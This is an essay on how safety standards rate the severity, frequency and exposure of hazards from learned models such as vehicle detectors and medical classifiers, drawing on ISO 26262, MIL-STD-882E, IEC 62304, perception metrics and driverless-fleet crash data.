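| What the team rates | Probability used | Code | Risk level |
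|---|---|---|---|
| The usual injury, a few days off work | 0.0016 | 3C | Medium |
| A permanent partial disability | 0.0004 | 2D | Medium |
| A death, with the probability of a death | 0.00002 | 1D | Serious |
| A death, with the probability of any strike | 0.002 | 1C | High |

The last row is an easy mistake to make. It combines the severity of the rarest outcome with the total probability of all outcomes, as if every strike were fatal.

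Rating severity by the worst credible harm keeps many bruises from obscuring a rare death, and it spares assessors from deciding how many bruises equal a death. However, what counts as credible depends on the assessor's experience. An assessor who has seen a fatal forklift accident will judge one credible more readily than a colleague who hasn't.

Expected harm uses the whole range of outcomes, and it suits decisions about where to spend money. But it requires an exchange rate between harms of different severity. If a death counts as 100 lost-time injuries and a disability as 10, the average forklift strike amounts to about 3.8 lost-time injuries. If a death counts as 1,000, the figure is 12.8. Whether the forklift outranks a hazard with an expected harm of 8 lost-time injuries therefore depends on the exchange rate, which can't be measured.

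The annex rule in ISO 26262 is a compromise. It sets severity to the worst class whose chance exceeds 10%, so a critical injury counts if it occurs in one event out of nine but not if it occurs in one out of twelve. A team that wants to avoid this cutoff can rate each level of harm separately, as in the first three rows of the table, and act on the highest resulting risk. That takes more work, but the team doesn't have to set an exchange rate between levels of harm or decide which harms are credible.

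What counts as "credible" is even harder to define for a learned model. Engineers know that a relay can stick open or stick closed, and they can trace the consequences of each failure, but a learned detector can output almost anything. The physical limits of the machine it is part of put a firmer bound on the harm. For example, a forklift whose motor cannot exceed 6 km/h will not hit anyone at 20 km/h, whatever the detector outputs.

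### Why severity belongs to the system

The same reasoning leads to a more general argument, that a model has no severity of its own. A missed pedestrian is one error, and the harm depends on the vehicle's speed, weight and shape and on who is in front of it. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, use a formula that other researchers fitted to records of real pedestrian accidents. For impact speed V and a pedestrian of age A, the probability of death is

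P = e^x / (1 + e^x), where x = −8.0941 + 0.0012 V² + 0.0525 A.

The paper does not state the unit of V, but the coefficients give plausible results in km/h. With that reading, the formula gives these risks of death:

| Impact speed | Pedestrian aged 40 | Pedestrian aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 30 km/h | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| 50 km/h | 5% | 19% |
| 60 km/h | 16% | 48% |

Even the walking-pace figures are probably too high, because accident records rarely include collisions that hurt nobody. The risk of death passes 10%, roughly the border of S3, at about 56 km/h for the younger pedestrian and 43 km/h for the older one. If a company moves a detector from a campus shuttle travelling at 15 km/h to a car travelling at 60 km/h, the harm from a missed pedestrian becomes much more severe, even though the model is the same.

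A supplier of detectors that has to set priorities before it knows every vehicle its product will go into can rate severity for an assumed vehicle and top speed, provided it states them. The carmaker then has to check that these assumptions fit its vehicle. A model that plans the car's path as well as detecting objects also affects severity, because it sets the speed and so affects how hard the car hits. But the injury still depends on the car, and a speed limiter outside the model can lower the severity without retraining.

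### Testing by consequence

Most test scores for detectors count every error equally, regardless of the harm it could cause. Recall, for example, is the share of real objects that the model finds. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. A detector's recall can therefore improve because it finds more parked cars, even if it makes more of the misses that injure people.

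Many of the proposed ways to weight the errors use criticality, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as the need to perceive a particular object to avoid a dangerous situation. Criticality differs from severity. A car moving at 10 km/h may be about to hit the vehicle in front, which makes that vehicle highly critical, but the likely harm is a dent. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2020) also includes the damage a collision would cause.

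Gamerdinger and colleagues developed this approach further. They give each object a criticality between 0 and 1, based mainly on how soon a collision would occur, and a severity between 0 and 1, based on injury statistics. They multiply the two, and in the final score the worst error counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one. They tested the metric on 159 simulated scenarios that all end in a collision between two vehicles. The mean F1 score for object detection was 0.974 out of 1, but the mean safety score was 0.697 and the lowest was 0.019. In one scenario, the detector missed a car approaching from the left. As the two vehicles approached each other, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

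The sensors in this test were statistical simulations, not trained detectors, and the researchers didn't test whether detectors with better scores lead to fewer crashes. Their severity scale is also coarse near the top. Only collisions that are at least 50% likely to kill fall in the fatal band, 0.8 and above. The 40-year-old hit at 60 km/h gets 0.76 and the 70-year-old gets 0.78, although the 70-year-old's risk of death is three times as high. The annex rule in ISO 26262 would rate both S3.

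Liao and colleagues compared their metric with crashes in an earlier study, where they measured how closely several detection scores correlated with the collision rate in a driving simulator. The correlation was 0.925 for a score that penalises boxes placed too far away or too small to cover the object, and 0.806 and 0.699 for the two standard scores.

They then used the idea in training. The usual measure of a predicted box is its overlap with the true one, divided by the area the two cover together. Their version gives more weight to the parts of the object nearest the car. When they added it to the training of SparseDrive, which plans a path from camera images, the collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. The standard detection score also fell, from 52.43% to 51.46%, so a team choosing by that score would have kept the version that collided more often.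 A collision here means that the planned path would overlap another road user in a recorded drive, so the improvement still has to be shown on the road. Two other detectors improved on both kinds of score after similar training, so making a model safer doesn't always make it less accurate.

The same weighting changed a comparison between two laser-based detectors at an intersection near Munich. One used only the car's sensors and the other added sensors at the roadside. The roadside sensors raised the score, judged from the car's viewpoint, by 10.5 percentage points (from 57.0% to 67.5%) with ordinary overlap, but by only 0.7 points with the weighted overlap, because the combined system tended to place vehicles slightly too far away.

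Kaul and colleagues score a missed object by the hardest braking it would require, and a phantom object by the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. In two large driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for concern. Like the weighted overlap, their measure leaves out injury, so a cyclist and a lorry that require the same braking get the same score.

Weighting also makes test results less certain. If 93% of errors hardly matter, a test with 1,000 errors contains only 70 that do, so the result is much less certain than one that counts all 1,000 equally. The weights also depend on the vehicle, so a team that raises the top speed has to recompute the scores even if the model and the test images stay the same.

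### One faulty update in a whole fleet

A carmaker sends a retrained detector to its entire fleet overnight. The new version makes a car brake unnecessarily for a common type of road sign about once every 100 hours of driving. With 200,000 of these cars on the road the next morning, there are 2,000 false brakings an hour, or 10,000 in total if the carmaker needs five hours to withdraw the update. Because the team rates severity for one car in one situation, the severity class would be the same if those 10,000 events were spread over ten years.

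There is a good case for rating simultaneous crashes as more severe than the same number spread over time. Ambulances and hospitals can cope with a few crashes a day but not with hundreds in a morning. Blocked roads delay treatment, so the same injury can have a worse outcome. Identical copies of a learned model also make the same mistakes in the same conditions, so the first snowfall of the year could cause many crashes at once, as the update did.

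However, the number of events belongs under frequency. A team that raised severity because there are many cars and then counted events across the fleet would count the cars twice. The rating would also depend on sales, so the same brakes would need a higher ASIL in a popular model than in a rare one. And a more rigorous braking design may not be the best remedy for a bad update, since sending the update to 1% of the cars first would do more to limit the harm.

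The objections are right about the severity class for a single car, but they don't justify leaving out the fleet. A team can list "faulty update reaches all cars" as a separate hazardous event and rate its severity by the total harm before anyone could withdraw the update. The safety goal would then apply to the release process, which controls how many cars get a new version at once.

### One death and fifty

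A driverless coach that leaves a mountain road may kill fifty people. This event is S3 under ISO 26262 and catastrophic under MIL-STD-882E, the highest severity level on each scale. It would also be S3 with only one passenger aboard.

Regulators of chemical plants and dams often use an F-N curve, which shows, for each number N, how often accidents that kill N or more people are expected. A limit line on the same graph shows what is acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for instance, has proposed treating an industrial accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if it is more likely than one in 5,000 a year. The slope of the line sets how much rarer larger accidents must be. If accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, the line gives every death equal weight. The Dutch guideline for chemical sites is stricter and requires such accidents to be a hundred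 times rarer, with limits of one in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths and one in ten million for a hundred or more.

Adding an S4 to the car scale would make sense for coaches, and for lorries that carry fuel or chlorine. Without it, ISO 26262 requires no more of the developers of a driverless coach than of the developers of a two-seater with the same ratings. One practical objection is that most car crashes kill few people, and ASIL D is already the highest level, so somebody would have to invent requirements for a level above it. Another is that an F-N curve needs frequencies, and nobody has good ones for the rare errors of a learned model. The moral objection is that fifty accidents with one death each kill as many people as one accident with fifty, so spending more to prevent the single large accident may leave more people dead in the small ones.

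An extra severity class for accidents that kill many people would add little for private cars. If a vehicle can kill dozens at once, recording the number of people at risk alongside the severity class takes almost no effort, and it lets whoever accepts the risk decide how much worse many deaths are than one.

### Harm that is not bodily

A city uses a learned model to screen claims for housing support, and the model wrongly marks a valid claim as fraudulent. The family loses $12,000 and then its flat. On the ISO 26262 scale, this harm is S0 because nobody is injured. Under the monetary limits in MIL-STD-882E, the loss is negligible, the same category as a bruise. Those limits suit an organisation that loses aircraft, but they are a poor measure of harm to a household.

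If the model makes the same mistake with 50,000 families, the losses total $600 million. The Department of Defense defined a mishap in 1993 as an unplanned event "or series of events", so a team could record these losses as either 50,000 negligible mishaps or one catastrophic mishap.

Those who want to extend the scale can point out that eviction and debt do lasting damage, including to health, and that a hazard with no severity rating gets no safety work. The British product regulator already counts economic loss and the failure to deliver a benefit as harm. One argument against extending the scale is that no injury scale covers such losses. Doctors can agree that a ruptured liver is worse than a broken wrist, but there is no comparable body of knowledge for ranking an eviction against those injuries. Courts and appeal bodies also deal with wrongful refusals, and they can restore lost money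 but not a lost life. A single scale could also let a company offset more broken bones against fewer lost payments and report that the total had improved.

The better extension is to use a separate scale for each kind of harm, as some severity tables for language models do. For a refused benefit, the classes could depend on how long the loss lasts, whether it can be reversed, and what share of the household's income it takes. A payment that arrives two weeks late would be at the bottom of the scale, and the loss of a home would be near the top. The team would still have to decide whether to fix the benefit model or a dangerous lift first, but it would have to give its reasons openly, because the two harms would not share a category that made the choice look like a calculation.

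## Frequency of the hazardous event

A frequency is a number of events divided by an amount of use. Suppose a car brakes hard without cause once in 100,000 hours of driving. Over a life of 8,000 hours, that is 0.08 false brakings per car, so about one car in thirteen will do it at least once. Few of these events severely injure anyone, so a team that counts severe injuries gets a smaller figure, 1.2 per 10,000 cars. Under the example limits in MIL-STD-882E, the false brakings are "probable" and the severe injuries are "remote". Both ratings are correct, but someone who sees only the word "remote" can't tell which event the team counted.

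### Per hour, per demand and per lifetime

A rate per hour suits a function that runs all the time, such as power steering. A probability per demand suits a function that acts only when needed, such as an airbag. A probability per lifetime suits decisions about a whole product, because it gives the fraction of units that will ever cause the harm.

Converting a failure rate per demand into a rate per hour requires the demand rate. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car once in 2,000 hours, and the detector misses one such pedestrian in 1,000. The detector then misses a pedestrian 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or 0.004 times in a car's life. If pedestrians step in front of a delivery van ten times as often, the same detector misses ten times as many per hour. A rate per hour therefore always depends on the pattern of driving.

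IEC 61508 sets failure targets per demand for safety functions that have to act no more than once a year, and per hour for those that act more often or continuously.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

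The columns agree for a function that has to act once a year, since a year has roughly 10,000 hours.

The Department of Defense leaves the unit open. An optional appendix to MIL-STD-882E defines frequency as the actual or expected number of mishaps during a "specified exposure", which can be the life of one item, a number of missile firings, flight hours, miles driven or years of service. "Exposure" here means the amount of use, not the presence of people in danger. The appendix gives these example limits:

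| Level | Probability of a mishap |
|---|---|
| A, frequent | 0.1 or more |
| B, probable | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| C, occasional | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| D, remote | 0.000001 to 0.001 |
| E, improbable | Less than 0.000001 |

The main text also defines improbable as less than one in a million, but gives no unit, such as per hour or per lifetime. For the car, one in a million per lifetime is one mishap in eight billion hours. One in a million per hour means that 0.8% of cars have a mishap during their lives, which is occasional in the table if the team counts per lifetime.

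### Beliefs and benchmark scores

People also use probabilities to express how sure they are, and such a number can look like a frequency. Suppose engineers think there is a 5% chance that their detector mistakes a common type of toll gate for an obstacle, which would make the car brake falsely once in 1,000 hours. The expected rate is then one false braking in 20,000 hours, the same as for another detector with a known fault. With 200,000 cars on the road in each case, the known fault causes ten false brakings an hour on average. The suspected fault causes either none or about 200, because either every car has it or no car does.

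Testing also affects the two numbers differently. If the first car completes 5,000 representative hours without false braking, the engineers' 5% should fall to about 0.04%, since a car with the flaw would have only a 0.7% chance of that result. Testing the other car gives a more precise estimate of its rate but doesn't lower the rate itself. A team that enters a degree of belief in the frequency column should label it as one, because a few weeks of work might resolve the uncertainty.

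A benchmark error rate is the share of test examples that a model gets wrong, and the people who assembled the benchmark chose those examples. If half the images in a test set show night scenes, the error rate on that set is a poor estimate of how often the model will err in a car that does a tenth of its driving at night.

The step from wrong outputs to hazardous behaviour is just as uncertain. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a detector that sees a phantom obstacle in 0.1% of them makes 108 errors an hour. Suppose the car brakes only after five phantoms in a row. If the errors were independent, that would happen about once in nine billion hours. But a detector that mistakes a bridge for an obstacle in one image will probably do so in the next, so the actual rate could easily be once in 100,000 hours with the same benchmark score.

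### Why software lost its frequency rating

Software failures are systematic, so engineers can't measure wear as they can in a relay. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that measuring software as if it failed at random is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design flaws that matter.

A systematic flaw can still have a frequency. If power cuts interrupt a stroke twice a year, the press that resumes its stroke when the power returns makes two unintended strokes a year. However, an engineer can calculate this only after finding the flaw, and would then correct the program. The remaining flaws are unknown, and the history of other programs provides little evidence about them. In MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense argues from this lack of evidence that the failure probability of a single software function is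 "difficult at best" to determine, which leaves open whether a rate exists.

The standard instead combines severity with how much control the software has, which gives a software criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous: nothing else can detect the error and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
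| 2, semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to step in, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, redundant: a person or another system must complete the command, and there are independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, influential: the software informs an operator, who does not have to act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, no safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

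The index determines how much work the programme must do. At index 1, it must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software in depth for safety. At index 2 it no longer has to analyse the code, at index 3 it no longer has to analyse the design either, and at index 4 it only has to do safety-specific testing. Suppose false braking is a critical hazard. Whatever its estimated rate, the index is 1 if the detector can brake the car fully and nothing can stop it, and 2 if an independent radar check has time to cancel the braking.

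The Department of Defense states that this table is not an assessment of risk, and a low number does not mean that the design is unacceptable. If a programme leaves out the tasks for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the programme manager decides whether to pay for the tasks or seek formal acceptance of the risk. If the programme completes the tasks, engineers use the results to judge how much the software adds to the risk of the mishap, so probability returns at the end of the process.

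IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software (2006, amended 2015), requires makers assigning a safety class to assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1. The class then depends on whether the failure could lead to a hazardous situation, whether measures outside the software would keep the risk acceptable, and how severe the remaining harm could be. For an infusion pump, the maker assumes that the software commands an overdose. If a mechanical limiter reliably prevents the overdose from reaching the patient, the software can go in class A, the lowest. Without the limiter, the overdose could kill the patient, so the software goes in class C, the highest.

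Assuming that failure is certain prevents makers from using an optimistic estimate to justify a lower class. It also treats carefully and carelessly developed programs alike, and ignores any information the maker has about how often failures occur. For a model that misses 0.4% of fractures on scans, the assumption is a safe basis for choosing how to develop the model but a poor estimate of the risk to patients.

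### No AI rule in the military standard

The current edition of MIL-STD-882E treats a learned detector as software. It has changed only once since 2012, in September 2023. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, that change was meant to add requirements on reducing harm to civilians, and the other edits were minor. She lists no edits about AI. The Air Force supplement for the Arnold test site is based on the amended edition and rates software with the site's own version of the criticality matrix.

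The department has known about the gap for years. In *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a talk that gives his own views, Green (2023) quotes the cover letter of a January 2021 draft successor, MIL-STD-882F, which describes the existing guidance on AI as "woefully lacking". The draft's AI criticality index and matching matrix category were unfinished. DeLuca and Vega (2024), two officials in the Pentagon's engineering office, reported that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. They said the Air Force would prepare 882F in stages if the department approved a revision. Carmakers, by contrast, have had a separate document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, since 2024.

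The draft's cover letter only partly explains the gap by saying that software safety analysis had assumed deterministic software. A trained detector with fixed weights is normally deterministic too, meaning that the same image gives the same output. Engineers lack a way to tell from the design which images will produce a dangerous output.

An AI criticality index would keep the existing approach and prescribe tasks instead of a rate. Green also describes a Navy proposal of this type, with fourteen tasks in five stages from requirements to testing. By contrast, NAVAIR (2021), the command that buys the Navy's aircraft, argued in a presentation that the expectations for an AI system need to define a likelihood of success. It said this applies to AI-developed code but not to traditional code.

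### The case for a failure rate

A hospital uses a model to look for wrist fractures in X-rays from one scanner. Radiologists re-read 10,000 scans drawn at random from the past year and find 40 fractures that the model missed. The miss rate is 0.4% of scans, with a 95% interval of about 0.29% to 0.54%. This estimate seems complete. The model's weights are fixed and the scans come from a known stream, so each scan has a definite result and a definite share of scans leads to a miss. The random sample measures that share.

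The same reasoning gives a rate to any program, including the one that controls the press. But when engineers find the flaw in that program, they remove it, and a rate measured beforehand no longer applies. Nobody can trace the 40 missed fractures to a faulty line of code, and retraining might fix 30 of them but introduce 10 others. Learned models therefore keep making errors that their developers know about, often enough to count, and this is the best reason for bringing frequency back.

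### Where the case breaks down

Retraining changes the weights, so the hospital then has a different model, and the old audit is at best indirect evidence about it. The hospital can manage this by repeating the audit for each version. Random outputs are less of a problem than people often suppose, because dangerous outputs still occur at a usable rate. For example, a text generator might give a dangerous answer to the same question in 2% of attempts.

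Not knowing the stream of inputs is a more serious problem, though less serious than it sounds. The hospital doesn't need a mathematical description of all possible X-rays if it can draw a fair sample of the ones it receives. A carmaker that has not yet sold the car can't draw such a sample, and even a large sample can miss rare situations. If a kind of scene occurs once in 100,000 hours of driving on average, there is a 61% chance that 50,000 hours of recordings won't include it.

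The failure rate can also change when the stream of inputs changes. Suppose the hospital buys a second scanner, and the model misses fractures in 3% of the new scanner's images. If that scanner takes 30% of the scans, the overall miss rate rises from 0.4% to about 1.2%, although the model is the same. The rate therefore has to be reported with the conditions it covers. Khlaaf proposes specifying such conditions for AI systems in general by borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. She argues that without such limits, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to evaluate its risk.

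Adversaries pose the most serious problem for the idea of a failure rate. Suppose one in a million inputs from ordinary users makes a model give out dangerous instructions. Once somebody finds such an input and publishes it, anyone can produce the failure on every attempt. Its frequency then depends on how many people want to cause it and how quickly the developer blocks the input, and random sampling of past inputs measures neither.

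Khlaaf considers failure probabilities for AI systems an open problem because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. This is a strong objection to calculating a failure rate from the design, and it also weakens the alternative of requiring rigorous engineering. A thorough review of a detector's code may find mistakes in the training procedure, but the detector's behaviour also depends on the data. Khlaaf adds that techniques such as static analysis and formal verification, which give engineers confidence in ordinary software, do not yet carry over to learned models.

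Her objection applies less to a rate measured in operation, because the hospital's audit doesn't depend on any assumption about what the model learned. Her own rating framework for language models also requires a probability level. The objection holds for failures nobody has thought to look for, since an audit for missed fractures won't count other kinds of failure. A rate can also hide a pattern in the errors. If 35 of the 40 missed fractures are in children, the hospital should stop using the model on children, even if the overall rate of 0.4% seems low.

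Some researchers have tried to build the conditions into the estimate. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, published in 2023, Yi Dong, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues divide the possible inputs of a classifier into small cells. For each cell they estimate how likely an input from it is in operation and what share of its inputs the model gets wrong. They multiply the two and add up the results:

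P(error) = Σ P(input falls in cell) × P(error | cell)

A rough version with three invented cells shows the advantage.

| Weather | Share of images | Error rate in this weather | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rain | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fog | 1% | 1 in 100 | 10 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is 1.2 errors in 10,000 images, and fog causes 85% of them. If the car moves to a region with twice as much fog, the team can recalculate the total, about 2.2 in 10,000, without testing the model again. The actual method uses cells far smaller than "fog". The researchers tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and real ground robots as well as on standard image sets. The method is hard to apply because photographs can differ in so many ways that no team can fill in every cell of the table, so the team has to estimate most cells from their neighbours.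 The method also can't supply a probability for a kind of input missing from the operating data.

A learned model therefore has a usable failure rate when the team specifies the version, states the operating conditions, samples from them, and has no reason to expect an attacker. The hospital can meet these requirements. A carmaker can meet most of them for errors that happen every few thousand hours. Errors that kill people have to be much rarer than that, and the amount of testing needed makes their rate hard to measure.

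### How much testing a low rate requires

If failures occur at random with a constant rate, the earlier formula for failure-free testing implies that n hours without a failure show the rate is below about 3/n per hour, with 95% confidence. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour therefore takes about 300 million hours without a failure. A single failure in that time doesn't refute the claim, but the test then has to run longer.

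| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Hours needed to show 10⁻⁸ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 million |

A thousand test cars running day and night would need 34 years for the first row. A fleet of 200,000 customers' cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need about four, but this would mean testing the model on customers. If the carmaker replaces the model every three months, the fleet drives each version for only 18 million hours. The carmaker then cannot show a rate below about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for any one version, which is sixteen times the target, unless it can argue that evidence from the old version still counts.

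For functions that act on demand, the same rule applies to the number of demands, so 3,000 successes in a row support a failure probability below one in 1,000. The demands must be independent, so a hundred images of one pedestrian crossing the road count as roughly one demand.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of future safety than people tend to think. If a team initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible, then after n hours without a failure, the chance that the next n hours will also be failure-free is only even. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used this result in 1993 to argue that testing alone could not establish the very low failure rates then demanded of aircraft software.

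Evidence from outside the test can shorten the test. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues have applied a cautious version of this idea to self-driving cars. The assessor states a limited prior claim, such as 90% confidence that the car already meets its target, and the method uses the most pessimistic assumption compatible with that claim, so the result does not depend on an optimistic guess about the details. But the 90% is a degree of belief, and somebody has to justify it with evidence about how the developers built the car.

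### What driverless fleets have shown

The best-known use of this arithmetic for cars is *Driving to Safety*, which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published in 2016. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Tests for less severe outcomes need far less driving because those outcomes are more common. Injuries occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one.

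Fleets have since driven far enough to test how often the more common outcomes occur. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, its researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared its crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with human crash rates for the same places and types of road. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes per mile with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse.

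| Crashes compared | Reduction against human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections, with any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Between vehicles at intersections, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |

The reduction was 85% for crashes of all types with a suspected serious injury or worse, but this figure is much less certain because serious crashes are rare.

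These results are good evidence that the cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets, but they don't establish whether the cars also cause fewer deaths. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 56.7 million miles would produce 0.6 deaths on average, so a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 54% chance of causing none. By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven more than 127 million miles by September 2025. Over 127 million miles, the expected number of deaths is only 1.4, and the chance of none is 25%.

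The study has other limits. Waymo employees wrote it, although they took the crashes from reports that the company must file with the US road safety regulator. The human crash rates are estimates that have to allow for the many minor crashes people never report. The results cover certain cities and roads, and don't extend to snow, other companies' cars, or places Waymo hasn't yet entered. Waymo also updated its software during the period, so the figures average over several versions.

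For a risk assessment, the most important difference is between a crash and a hazardous event. A crash rate already reflects how often other people were in the car's way and how often they avoided it, so multiplying it by ratings for exposure and controllability would count those factors twice. It also covers the whole vehicle, including its different sensors and backup systems. An engineer therefore can't use it to calculate how often the detector misses pedestrians.

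Dangerous behaviour can also recur without affecting the crash rate. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which American drivers must not do while children are getting on or off. The fault was systematic, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that cars kept passing stopped buses even after Waymo had updated the software. No child had been hit, so the fault would not have appeared in a count of injuries.

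## Exposure to the situation in which it matters

A driverless taxi that ignores stopped school buses endangers a child only when it meets a bus with children getting on or off, which doesn't happen on most trips. Exposure measures how often a car is in such a situation, or for what share of its operating time. ISO 26262 defines exposure as being in a situation that could be dangerous if the failure being assessed happened at the same time. The rating describes roads, traffic and weather, and doesn't include how likely the failure is.

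### The classes from E0 to E4

An annex to ISO 26262 offers two ways to choose an exposure class, by duration and by frequency.

| Class | Name | Share of operating time | Number of occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Incredible | No figure | No figure |
| E1 | Very low probability | No figure | Less than once a year for the great majority of drivers |
| E2 | Low probability | Less than 1% | A few times a year for the great majority of drivers |
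| E3 | Medium probability | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4 | High probability | More than 10% | Almost every drive |

E0 is for extremely unusual events, such as an aircraft landing on the motorway. The team leaves these out of the assessment but has to record why. In a study of lane-centring systems, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, put high-speed driving on a divided highway in E4, the highest exposure class, because it takes up more than 10% of operating time.

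The two columns can lead to quite different ratings. Most drivers reverse out of a parking space on almost every drive, which makes reversing E4 by frequency. But if reversing takes 10 seconds of a 30-minute drive, it is only 0.6% of operating time, which makes it E2 by duration. A hazard rated S3 and C3, such as running over a child behind the car, is then ASIL D by frequency but ASIL B by duration.

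The consultancy Kugler Maag recommends using the duration column for a fault with an immediate effect, such as headlights going out at night, and the frequency column for a fault that stays hidden until a particular situation arises, such as an airbag that will not fire in a collision.

If a motor controller fails once in a million hours and the car surges at once, only one surge in 180 will happen while the car is reversing, which is once in 180 million hours. If a rear sensor fails at the same rate and nobody notices, nearly every failure leads to a blind reversal on the next drive, so this happens about once in a million hours.

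A flaw in a learned model usually resembles the dead sensor. A rear-camera model that never learned to recognise a crouching child has this flaw from the day the car is sold, but the flaw does no harm until a child crouches behind the car. The risk depends on how many times that happens rather than how long it lasts, so frequency is usually a better basis than duration for rating a learned model's exposure.

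### Where the values come from

Few teams measure exposure themselves. The German car industry's association (VDA) publishes a catalogue of driving situations with their exposure classes, and Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, notes that its tables cover a wide range of scenarios. According to VDA (2023), experts assign the classes after evaluating various data sources. The classes are therefore judgements informed by data, although *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes the catalogue's content as statistical data. They also focus on cars, so a maker of buses or delivery vans can't simply copy them.

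In a study of automated buses for the US Federal Transit Administration, analysts estimated exposure from national averages, using ISO 26262, recommended practice J2980 from the engineering standards body SAE International, and their own engineering judgement. They warned that an average can mislead, because a bus with a steep hill on its route climbs it every day, even though steep hills are rare for the average car. Buses also meet more pedestrians than cars do, because people gather at the stops.

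The frequency classes can also hide such differences among car drivers. If 2% of drivers cross a mountain pass every day and the rest never do, a team could rate the pass E1 because the great majority of drivers meet it less than once a year. That rating would understate the exposure of the drivers who cross it daily.

### Other meanings of exposure

In machinery, exposure means people being near the hazard. According to TechOverflow's *ISO 13849* (2026), a blog post that summarises the guidance, exposure is frequent if a person is in danger more than once every 15 minutes or for more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time. The designer applies the one-twentieth limit to each shift separately. Someone who spends 30 minutes of an eight-hour shift near the blade therefore has frequent exposure, even if this happens on only one day a month. The car classes would instead average over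 all the shifts, and over 20 shifts the same 30 minutes is 0.3% of the time.

Car engineers ask how often a car is in surroundings where a failure could hurt somebody. The machinery sense of exposure would be of little use for the car's occupants, since they are near the hazard whenever the car moves.

In climate research, exposure means whatever a hazard could damage, such as the houses on a flood plain. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) adapts this usage from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its example is a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and under exposure it lists the legal principles at stake, including equality and the right to a defence. In this scheme, exposure affects the severity of the harm rather than its likelihood. Exposure in a car assessment is a share of time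 and affects likelihood, so a team that used the paper's definition there would be counting a severity factor as part of the likelihood.

Exposure is also different from volume of use. If a carmaker sells twice as many cars, it should expect about twice as many injuries, but each car still spends the same share of its time in fog. ISO 26262 doesn't let a team lower the exposure class because only some cars have the system. MIL-STD-882E, however, uses "exposure" to mean volume of use. The number of deployments of a general-purpose AI model also measures volume of use. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) introduces the car rating as "likelihood", which a reader could easily take for the likelihood of the failure.

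### The assumption behind the discount

Moving a situation down one exposure class lowers the ASIL by one level, unless it is already at the lowest level. This reduction assumes that the situation and the failure are independent. For example, a worn relay is as likely to stick in fog as in sunshine, so if 1% of driving is in fog, about 1% of the relay's failures will happen in fog.

The Federal Transit Administration analysts describe exposure slightly differently from ISO 26262, as the likelihood of being in the situation "when the hazard occurs". Both definitions give 1% for the relay, but they can give very different values for a learned detector.

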